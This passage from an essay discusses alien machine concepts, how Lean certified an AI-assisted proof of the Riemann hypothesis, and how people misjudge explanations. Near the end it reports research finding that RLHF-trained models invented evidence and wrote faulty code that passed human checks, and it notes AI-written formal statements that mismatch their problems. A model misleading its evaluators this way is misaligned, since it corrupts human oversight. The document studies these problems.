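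Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people may not have enough time to work through some explanations. A language model that is small by current standards might contain a billion adjustable numbers, and it does roughly one multiplication with each to produce one word or part of a word. At ten seconds a multiplication, the clerk would need more than 300 years without sleep to do the same. Just reading Alpöge's proof, at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years.

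Nobody has to understand things in such detail if there is a shorter explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of explanations as a kind of compression. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. But purely random data cannot be compressed, and some facts may have no short explanation because of how the world is, rather than because of a defect in the human mind. A machine with a large enough memory could perhaps still take in the long explanation. People would then be unable to understand something that the machine understood, even without any closure of McGinn's kind.

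### Alien concepts

McGinn and Chomsky compare people with other animals, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them with machines. If C_M is the set of concepts that a machine has and C_H is the set that a person has, then C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that the person lacks. She may be able to acquire some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation, as chess grandmasters have done with concepts from a chess program. Those she cannot acquire are the alien concepts.

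Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts do not matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, if they have enough time, good explanations and aids to memory and thought. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say exactly which class of intelligence they mean. They are interested in the conjecture because mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the mechanisms inside neural networks, could hardly succeed if most of a network's concepts were alien. That is a good reason to investigate the conjecture, but they offer no argument that either form is true.

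It is hard to give an example of a concept that nobody can understand, but Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe what meeting one might be like. People in a community have begun to die younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances. The factor might be an unnamed parasite. Or it might be a cause that cuts across categories such as disease and violence, so that people would not know what sort of thing to look for.

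Some philosophers have argued that people can always translate a speaker's language by watching what the speaker does and says in different situations. Cappelen and Dever doubt this. People might see that a machine was sorting things into categories but find that no human category matched the machine's. The method also relies on the speaker having beliefs and desires, which a machine may not have.

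They think people could still communicate with the machine to some degree. One way is to pair its concept with a human one that has a similar role, much as a listener can treat "ouch" as a report of pain although it is not a statement. Another is to adopt the machine's concept by stipulating that "gloobish" means having whatever feature the machine detects when its red light flashes. Public health officials could then test whether people live longer in towns with fewer gloobish things. They might save many lives, but they would not understand why being gloobish is dangerous.

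In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose searching language models for internal representations that have no adequate human counterpart. They begin by counting the possible distinctions among a network's states. A network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Each way of separating some of these states from the rest is a possible distinction, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ distinctions, a number with 309 digits. People could describe any of them by listing the states, but in a large network most of the lists would be too long to be practical. If the units can take any value on a continuous scale, there are more distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no description.

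This is weak evidence for alien concepts. Nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary groupings that no network would use, and Pierucci and his co-authors agree that only experiments can reveal which ones a trained model uses. The same arithmetic applies to the cells in a human brain, yet nobody concludes that people think in alien concepts.

Their remarks about how researchers search are more persuasive. Most methods start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for a corresponding pattern inside the model. Researchers who search this way will mostly find familiar concepts, whether or not the model contains others.

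### What would count as evidence

Pierucci and colleagues look for three signs that a model may be using a concept people lack: the same internal pattern recurs in different contexts, changing it changes the model's behaviour consistently, and human descriptions of what it represents keep failing or shifting while the pattern stays stable. One of their hypothetical examples is a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, to a musical phrase that does not end as the listener expects, and to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "A broken expectation" roughly covers all three. If that description often failed to predict which new cases would activate the pattern, the model might be using a distinction people have no word for.

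A pattern with all three signs might still not be alien. Someone may later find an ordinary description of it, or it may be a mixture of two familiar concepts, in which case every attempt to describe it as a single concept would fail.

Evidence that a concept is not alien is easier to recognise. If even one person learns the concept well enough to predict how the machine will classify unfamiliar cases, and what will follow from those classifications, then the concept is not alien. That success is weaker evidence about other concepts, because people will probably learn the easiest ones first.

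Failure cannot settle the question in the same way. A concept is untranslatable only if no explanation of it would ever work, but people can only have failed with the explanations they have tried. Nobody could read the Linear B tablets for about fifty years after archaeologists dug them up in Crete, until Michael Ventris worked out in 1952 that they were in an early form of Greek. Repeated failure is still some evidence that a concept is untranslatable. The evidence is stronger if many people with different training have tried for a long time, if other machines learn the concept quickly, and if the human learners do not improve at all. Slow improvement would suggest that the concept is hard to learn but not impossible.

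Proving that a concept is untranslatable would take more than a record of failed attempts to translate it. Mathematicians tried for more than two thousand years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible, by showing that π is not the kind of number those tools can produce.

McGinn tried something similar for consciousness. He described how people form concepts and argued that they could never form a concept of P, the property that explains how the brain produces consciousness. Boudry and colleagues object that this argument undermines itself, because McGinn has to know a good deal about what people supposedly cannot understand. That is less of a problem with machines, since researchers can measure when an internal pattern is active and what it does without knowing what it means.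 But to show that its meaning is beyond people, they would also need a theory of which concepts people can learn, and nobody has one nearly as precise as the theory of ruler-and-compass constructions.

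## Certifying a result that nobody understands

People can check some of a machine's conclusions without knowing how much of its reasoning they could understand. The simplest examples are in arithmetic.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 among the numbers he believed to be prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not prime, using a test that can reveal that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors in 1903:

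2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole is said to have spent "three years of Sundays" on the search. Anyone can check his result by long multiplication, which takes 108 one-digit products and some addition. Finding the smaller factor by dividing by one prime after another would take more than ten million divisions.

The pair of factors is a certificate that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. Multiplying them proves the claim but doesn't show how Cole found them or why these two primes are the factors. Part of the reason is that every prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134 (twice 67), which follows from a theorem of Fermat's. The smaller factor, for example, is 134 × 1,445,580 + 1. A person could do the multiplication correctly without noticing this pattern.

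The Riemann hypothesis has no certificate as short as that. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database contains more than 103 billion of these other zeros, all with real part ½. One of these with a different real part would certify that the hypothesis is false, but no finite list of zeros could certify that it is true, because there are infinitely many.

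A proof can certify a result that nobody understands, if its author writes it in enough detail for a program to check. *The Mathematician at the Wall*, an online essay, describes the difference between checking a proof and finding one. In any sufficiently rich formal theory, a program can always determine whether a given text is a valid proof, but no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof.

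### How Lean checks a proof

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project to prove that computer code is correct, not to do number theory.

An author begins by writing the claim in Lean, where every term has a definition that builds on simpler ones. People had done this for the Riemann hypothesis before any AI system proved it. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement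 excludes that point.

Every proof also relies on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as one, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets them pick a member of any non-empty collection without giving a rule for picking it. An author can add more. Someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line, and Lean will report no error. But Lean can also list every axiom that a proof uses, which makes such additions easy to catch.

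The author then writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands that Lean's automation expands into a complete argument. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step of that argument. For example, if a step goes from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", the kernel checks that the two As match once all the definitions are unfolded, and rejects the step if they don't. However unreliable the automation or the AI system is, the kernel will catch its mistakes.

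The kernel itself could contain a mistake, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, like any software, has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written other versions of the kernel in different languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The article also explains that using a kernel to check an AI model's work is less circular than it sounds, because AI models are statistical, whereas a kernel applies fixed rules literally.

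### What people still have to check

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. She asks for a proof that above any number N there are two different primes p and q with (p − q)² ≤ 4. This expresses the conjecture correctly in ordinary arithmetic. But if she has declared p and q as natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 11 − 101 is 0. Any two different primes above N then satisfy the inequality, as long as p is the smaller. The formal statement can be proved in a few lines, and every kernel will accept the proof, though the twin prime conjecture is still open.

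The danger is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that people had recently found flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, such as statements that do not match the problem or proofs that depend on non-standard assumptions. Deliberate cheating is another danger. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Violeta Hernández recalls that when someone proposed an automated system for registering verified proofs, other users immediately came up with ways to fool it.

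Lean's users have since built tools that compare the theorem in a large body of code with a separate statement that people have read and approved. An expert then has to read only that statement and the definitions it relies on, which is much less work than reading the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude worked on the hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, while Claude supplied key steps near the end. One of these steps concerned a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested setting the chain's length to the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge admitted that he had not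 mastered some of the mathematics, including the more general theory of such functions.

On 20 November he released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note seemed to be the work of an insane person, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on the basis of four checks:

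- Experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

The export mattered because Lean source files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious author could use this to interfere with the check. An exported proof cannot run programs. Mint reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees still depend on standard set theory, but they answer the worry that Lean's own logic might be flawed.

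HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks on the proof. The checker nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five of the files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. He found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covered a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

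Human readers take far longer to check a proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it, according to Understanding AI.

The certificate was immediately useful. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". One of them, proved by Lowell Schoenfeld in 1976, limits the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are below a number x. For any x above 2,657, the error is less than √x ln x / 8π. At one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130, and the limit is about 550. Before November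 2026, nobody knew that the limit holds for every such x. It is now a theorem, and mathematicians can use it without understanding why the hypothesis is true. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that the situation was ridiculous, because mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

### Length and depth

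At first people thought the proof might be hopelessly long, because Alpöge had said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages and several newspapers repeated the figure. According to Techno-Science (2026), he said on 23 November that the number was a joke, but admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. The joke was no reason to doubt the result, since the checks had never relied on his word.

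Shorter and more readable versions followed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's code | 17.4 million lines | Complete proof |
| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Main ideas, with some steps unproved |
| 25 November | Readable code by Luke Sernau and colleagues | About 300,000 lines | Complete proof |
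| 25 November | Compact code by the same team | About 76,000 lines | Complete proof |
| By early December | The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | Step-by-step argument in prose |
| By early December | Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | Step-by-step argument in prose |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | Why one inequality implies the hypothesis |

Sernau works at Anthropic, and his team also used Claude. The team's compact version is less than half a percent as long as the original and proves the same main theorems, so most of the original's length was not due to the difficulty of the problem. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had finished checking the compact version by 26 November.

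At ten seconds a line, a person could read the compact version in about 27 eight-hour days, compared with about sixteen years for the original. Understanding it would take longer. Siniša Slijepčević, who led the Zagreb team that turned the proof into an article, told srednja.hr that a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole argument but would probably need several years.

According to Slijepčević, at least ten summaries of the basic ideas appeared within a day of the release, but they covered only the easiest 15 to 20% of the proof. Most of the difficulty was in constructing one complicated object, the "theta tower". Dozens of AI agents spent four days untangling it, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. Slijepčević thinks the most valuable ideas are probably in this part.

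Holtz's note is only six pages long because it leaves out the proof of its main inequality. According to MeteoWeb, she defines a running total that records certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She weights the sample at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so the samples can stand in for the whole range. If the weighted sum stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a zero with a real part other than ½ would push the sum above the limit. Readers can learn from this why the inequality is enough, but they need the complete proof, with its chain of theta lifts, to learn why it holds.

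Rubinstein's guide goes further into the argument, setting out the proof in 15 steps, according to Root.cz. One central idea, Root.cz reports, is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a simple case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size must be zero. The proof uses a far more elaborate version of this conflict between divisibility and size to limit how unevenly the primes can be spread.

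Mathematicians are still unsure how new these ideas are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that at first glance the proof seemed to use completely different ingredients from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, while his colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was new. Slijepčević says mathematicians agree that this is not the most elegant proof, which would show the real reason the hypothesis is true. He believes such a proof exists.

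There is some evidence that the method has uses beyond the original problem. On 29 November the company Axiom Math extended it to further functions of the same general kind. The code for this extension relies on three extra axioms, each of which stands for a published theorem. Lean cannot confirm that each axiom matches its theorem, so here too people have to check.

### Whether Alpöge should have released it

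Alpöge published the proof before he fully understood it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called this "frankly completely outrageous" in The New York Times. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing the result, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

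David Holmes, a mathematician who co-wrote a declaration on AI and authorship, told Quanta Magazine that an author has traditionally filled several roles: having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions about the work. Alpöge could take responsibility for the release, but he could not yet answer some questions about the proof.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended the release in remarks reported by Hindustan Times. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. Borrowing Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the one with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

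The next two weeks largely supported his view. Because the code was public, Rubinstein, the Zagreb team, Naskręcki and Holtz could start explaining it without waiting for Alpöge to learn the subject. But Granville also had a point. Other people did much of the explaining, and if Anthropic had waited five days, it could have released 76,000 lines rather than 17 million. Slijepčević says the proof used results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code did not credit. Readers discovered this only when they interpreted the code. An ordinary paper would have cited them, so anyone trying to follow the argument would have known where to look.

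### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years earlier about the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with a computer's help. They assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one. The computer then showed that, for every arrangement on the list, a four-colouring of a smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of any map that contained the arrangement. Every map smaller than the supposed one can be coloured with four colours, so the supposed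 map could be too, which is a contradiction. The computer work took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could check it all by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) argued that accepting the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole of it and follow each step. No one can survey the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believe it because they trust computers to be reliable, and that trust rests on experience, as knowledge in physics does. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a colleague called Simon, a genius who proved many important theorems in the usual way. Later Simon began to announce results whose proofs were too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a proof.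 Tymoczko asked how trusting a computer differed from trusting Simon.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what makes something a proof. He thought Appel and Haken had given mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that people who rely on them already trust that whoever did the calculating was reliable.

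These replies do not fully answer Tymoczko, because confidence in a computer proof does depend partly on experience with computers. But confidence in a proof that people have read also depends on experience with people, and Kempe's proof was surveyable but wrong. Nobody else could repeat what Simon did, but anyone with a suitable computer can run several independent checkers on the same Lean proof. Georges Gonthier did something like this for the four-colour theorem in 2005, when he formalised the whole proof in Coq, another proof assistant. People then had to trust only a kernel that other mathematicians also used, rather than programs written specially for the problem.

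Gonthier's work made the four-colour theorem more certain but no clearer. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises an interview in which Terence Tao points out that the theorem still has no conceptually clear proof. Half a century of work by people and computers has not produced one, so a certified result will not necessarily get a good explanation soon.

### What a correct proof is worth

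Yehuda Rav's *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999) imagines Pythiagora, a computer that instantly gives the right answer to any mathematical question. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians who try to prove a conjecture invent methods and concepts that are often worth more than the conjecture. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, have produced powerful methods for studying primes, though the conjecture is still unproved. In Rav's view, proofs contain the mathematical knowledge, and theorems summarize it much as headlines summarize news.

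Lean differs from Pythiagora because somebody has to give it a proof, and that proof contains its methods even when nobody has worked them out yet. Within two weeks, mathematicians had begun to extract some methods from Alpöge's code. But a reader who knows only that the kernel accepted the code learns hardly more from it than from the oracle. Before the proof appeared, Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that if nobody could read a Lean proof of the hypothesis, he would not regard it as a proof for himself. De Moura, by contrast, thought that high confidence in the result would be a great achievement even if no one understood it at first.

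James Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson have recently argued that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean roughly that it advances knowledge or understanding. Kempe's failed proof illustrates why correctness might not be necessary. No one could have formalised it, because it was wrong, but Heawood used its main idea to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken's method developed from Kempe's. Correctness might not be sufficient either. If someone added a million irrelevant steps to a valid formal proof, the kernel would still accept it, but a reader would learn less from it.

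Jeremy Avigad and Yacin Hamami have defended the standard view that a proof in ordinary mathematical prose is correct if it could be turned into a formal one. An obvious difficulty is that one bad step ruins a formal proof, and no human reader can inspect millions of steps without making a mistake. Avigad answers that mathematicians have habits that make them reliable anyway. They divide long arguments into parts they can check separately, test claims on examples and approach the same result from different directions. So formal correctness can be the standard a proof has to meet, even though people normally use other means to find out whether it does.

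Avigad and Hamami's view is about what makes a proof correct, and a proof may be worth having for other reasons too, so their view conflicts less with Weatherall and Wolfson's than it may seem to. Weatherall and Wolfson are right that a certificate can leave out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. But if knowing that a theorem is true has epistemic value, the claim that correctness is not sufficient for such value looks too strong. Someone who relies on Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes gains knowledge from the certificate. The part of Kempe's idea that survived was the part Heawood could use in a correct proof.

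### Where there is no checker

Even in mathematics, the kernel checks only the code. The prose accounts of Alpöge's proof are separate documents, written largely with AI, and Root.cz reports that the two longest had not yet received a complete independent human review. An account could describe the key step wrongly and the code would still compile, so readers have to judge the explanation for themselves.

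Outside mathematics, software usually cannot certify even the conclusion, a point Hindustan Times makes about medicine and materials science. A formal proof needs an exact statement and axioms that everyone accepts, and most claims about the world have neither. Given the laws of physics and a description of the device, Lean could certify the calculation that one of Krenn's gravitational-wave detectors would be unusually sensitive, but not that a real mirror behaves as the description assumes. A clinical trial can give strong evidence that metformin works, but it cannot prove it as a multiplication proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 has factors, and the trial may reveal very little about why the drug works.

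In philosophy, the premises are usually in dispute. Someone could write out McGinn's argument about consciousness in Lean and confirm that his conclusion follows from his premises. His critics would still deny his premise that a property that explains consciousness would have to take away our bewilderment, and Lean can't check whether that premise is true.

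## How people judge explanations they only partly follow

When no program can check an explanation, a judge often has little to go on except whether it convinces her. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver why her car stalls on cold mornings. She follows about half of what he says, and it sounds right. She then has to decide how much weight to give that impression.

### How much it means to be convinced

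The answer depends on how often wrong explanations also sound right to her. Probability theory expresses this in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced if correct) / P(convinced if wrong)

The prior odds are her odds that the explanation is correct before she considers how convincing it is, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. Suppose she starts at even odds, and correct explanations convince her 90% of the time. If wrong ones convince her 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and her belief should rise from 50% to only about 53%. If wrong ones convince her 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and her belief should rise to 90%.

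When an explanation convinces someone, how much her belief in it should rise depends on the ratio of how often correct explanations convince her to how often wrong ones do. How easily she is convinced overall matters much less. If correct explanations of particle physics convince someone only 20% of the time, but wrong ones convince him 10% of the time, his ratio is 2, and his belief should rise from 50% to 67%. The result also depends on how likely the explanation seemed beforehand. If a driver thinks that only one in ten of her mechanic's explanations is correct, even a ratio of 9 should raise her belief only to 50%.

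She can't find out her own ratio by introspection, because a wrong explanation that convinces her feels just like a correct one. But psychologists can estimate such ratios by giving people explanations of known quality.

### The sense of understanding

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices. In their first experiment, 16 graduate students at Yale rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. Their ratings fell after they wrote out, step by step, how some of these worked, and fell further after they tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

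People were much better at judging whether they knew the plot of a film or the steps of a recipe. They were most overconfident about devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for something they already know. Someone who follows half of an explanation may make a similar mistake if that half makes her feel she understands the rest.

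In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested how 81 people with no training in neuroscience rated explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one, which was circular, was that they make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each explanation added that brain scans had shown activity in the frontal lobes, which had no bearing on the explanation's quality.

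On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations scored 0.86 on average without the irrelevant neuroscience sentence and 0.90 with it. Bad ones scored −0.73 without it and 0.16 with it. The sentence cut the gap between good and bad explanations by more than half, almost entirely by making the bad ones more appealing. In terms of the odds formula, it raised P(convinced if wrong) and left P(convinced if correct) about the same. It also swayed students who had taken a course in cognitive neuroscience. It did not sway a group of 48 experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying with the extra sentence.

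The philosopher J. D. Trout had already argued, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), that this feeling is no guide to truth. He thought it often comes from overconfidence or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once you know it. Both can produce the feeling whether or not an explanation is true. If they were its only source, the ratio in the formula would be 1, and finding an explanation convincing would be no evidence that it was correct.

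Some philosophers and psychologists think the feeling of understanding is useful. Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which would give a lot of understanding if they were true, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. He thought scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that this works fairly well. Stephen Grimm argued in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) that the feeling is about as reliable as the beliefs a person already has, because an explanation feels right when it fits them. Alison Gopnik compared the feeling to the pleasure of sex. She argued that it rewards children and scientists for looking for causes, so it can be useful even if it is often mistaken.

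Weisberg's results support Grimm's view more than Trout's. Even the novices rated good explanations well above bad ones when the explanations contained no neuroscience, and the experts resisted the added neuroscience. So the feeling of understanding is decent evidence for someone who knows the field, provided that nobody has added something to make the bad explanations more appealing. Grimm's view offers less reassurance when the explainer is more capable than the judge, because the judge lacks many of the beliefs that would make her feeling reliable.

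### Explanations of what an AI system did

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct an explanation was and measured how this affected people's understanding. Their 200 participants looked at jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Curves in class A had an added peak and those in class B had an added dip, but random peaks and dips of similar size made the added one hard to spot. The explanation was a coloured band over the stretch of the curve that the AI had supposedly relied on. Some participants saw the band in exactly the right place. For the others, it overlapped the right stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

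Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, though that group's accuracy was barely better than chance. If a participant was equally likely to have received either kind of explanation, feeling that she understood should raise her belief that hers was the correct kind from 50% to about 61%. This is only a rough estimate, because participants were asked whether they understood the AI, not the explanation.

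A judge who can test herself by predicting answers should pay more attention to her score than to how well she thinks she understands, because the score is far more informative. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while none of the 98 participants with 70% or 55% overlap got more than 15. She should still interpret her score carefully. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong one and two saw no pattern, although some of these 11 may just have had trouble putting the rule into words. More than half of the participants with fully correct explanations did not score that high.

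People also infer things that an explanation doesn't show. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) showed nine interviewees explanations of an AI system's decisions about raising credit card limits. One kind of chart showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered her score, and another showed how the score would change if one fact changed. The interviewees mostly read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer, but when they didn't, interviewees often made a plausible assumption about how a chart worked and inferred an answer from that. For example, some judged how important a fact was from the shape of the second kind of chart.

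Giving users more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct their misreadings. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that told users what their current chart could not show before offering a different one. In an online study with 316 people, this made users significantly better at recognising conclusions that a chart did not support. People who misread an explanation seem to need to be told what is wrong with their reading, as well as given more information.

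In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who use AI may make similar mistakes. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because their AI tools predict it well. They may also think they are considering every possible hypothesis, when they are considering only those the tools can test, or believe the tools have no point of view. Messeri and Crockett base this on earlier psychology research, including Rozenblit and Keil's. They did not test how often scientists make these mistakes.

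### When explainers learn what convinces people

AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to give more of the kinds of answers that people approve of. This should make the answers more accurate if people can recognise correct ones, but otherwise it may just make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of its answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The model had learned to select or invent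 evidence for its answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

This has a large effect in the odds formula. If a judge accepts 90% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones, and starts from even odds, she should be 90% confident that an explanation she finds convincing is correct. If her acceptance of wrong explanations rises by 24 points, to 34%, she should be only about 73% confident. She would not notice the change, because the explanations would seem just as good to her.

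Later experiments had similar results. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people had more confidence in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though those answers were no more accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Persuading someone about politics is different from explaining something to them, but a judge could easily confuse the two.

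Judging an explanation by its coherence is not much safer than judging it by its persuasiveness. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models tune software and explain their choices. Where the models could observe little of what caused their results, their choices worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. Where they could observe more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices worked. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a reader who judged by coherence alone would have missed the gap. The study covered only two technical tasks, and the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

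In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) raises a related worry about proofs. He points out that human authors usually leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times. Readers can see from these traces where to slow down. AI systems can write so smoothly that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so readers lose one of the cues that used to help them find mistakes.

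### Mathematicians as referees

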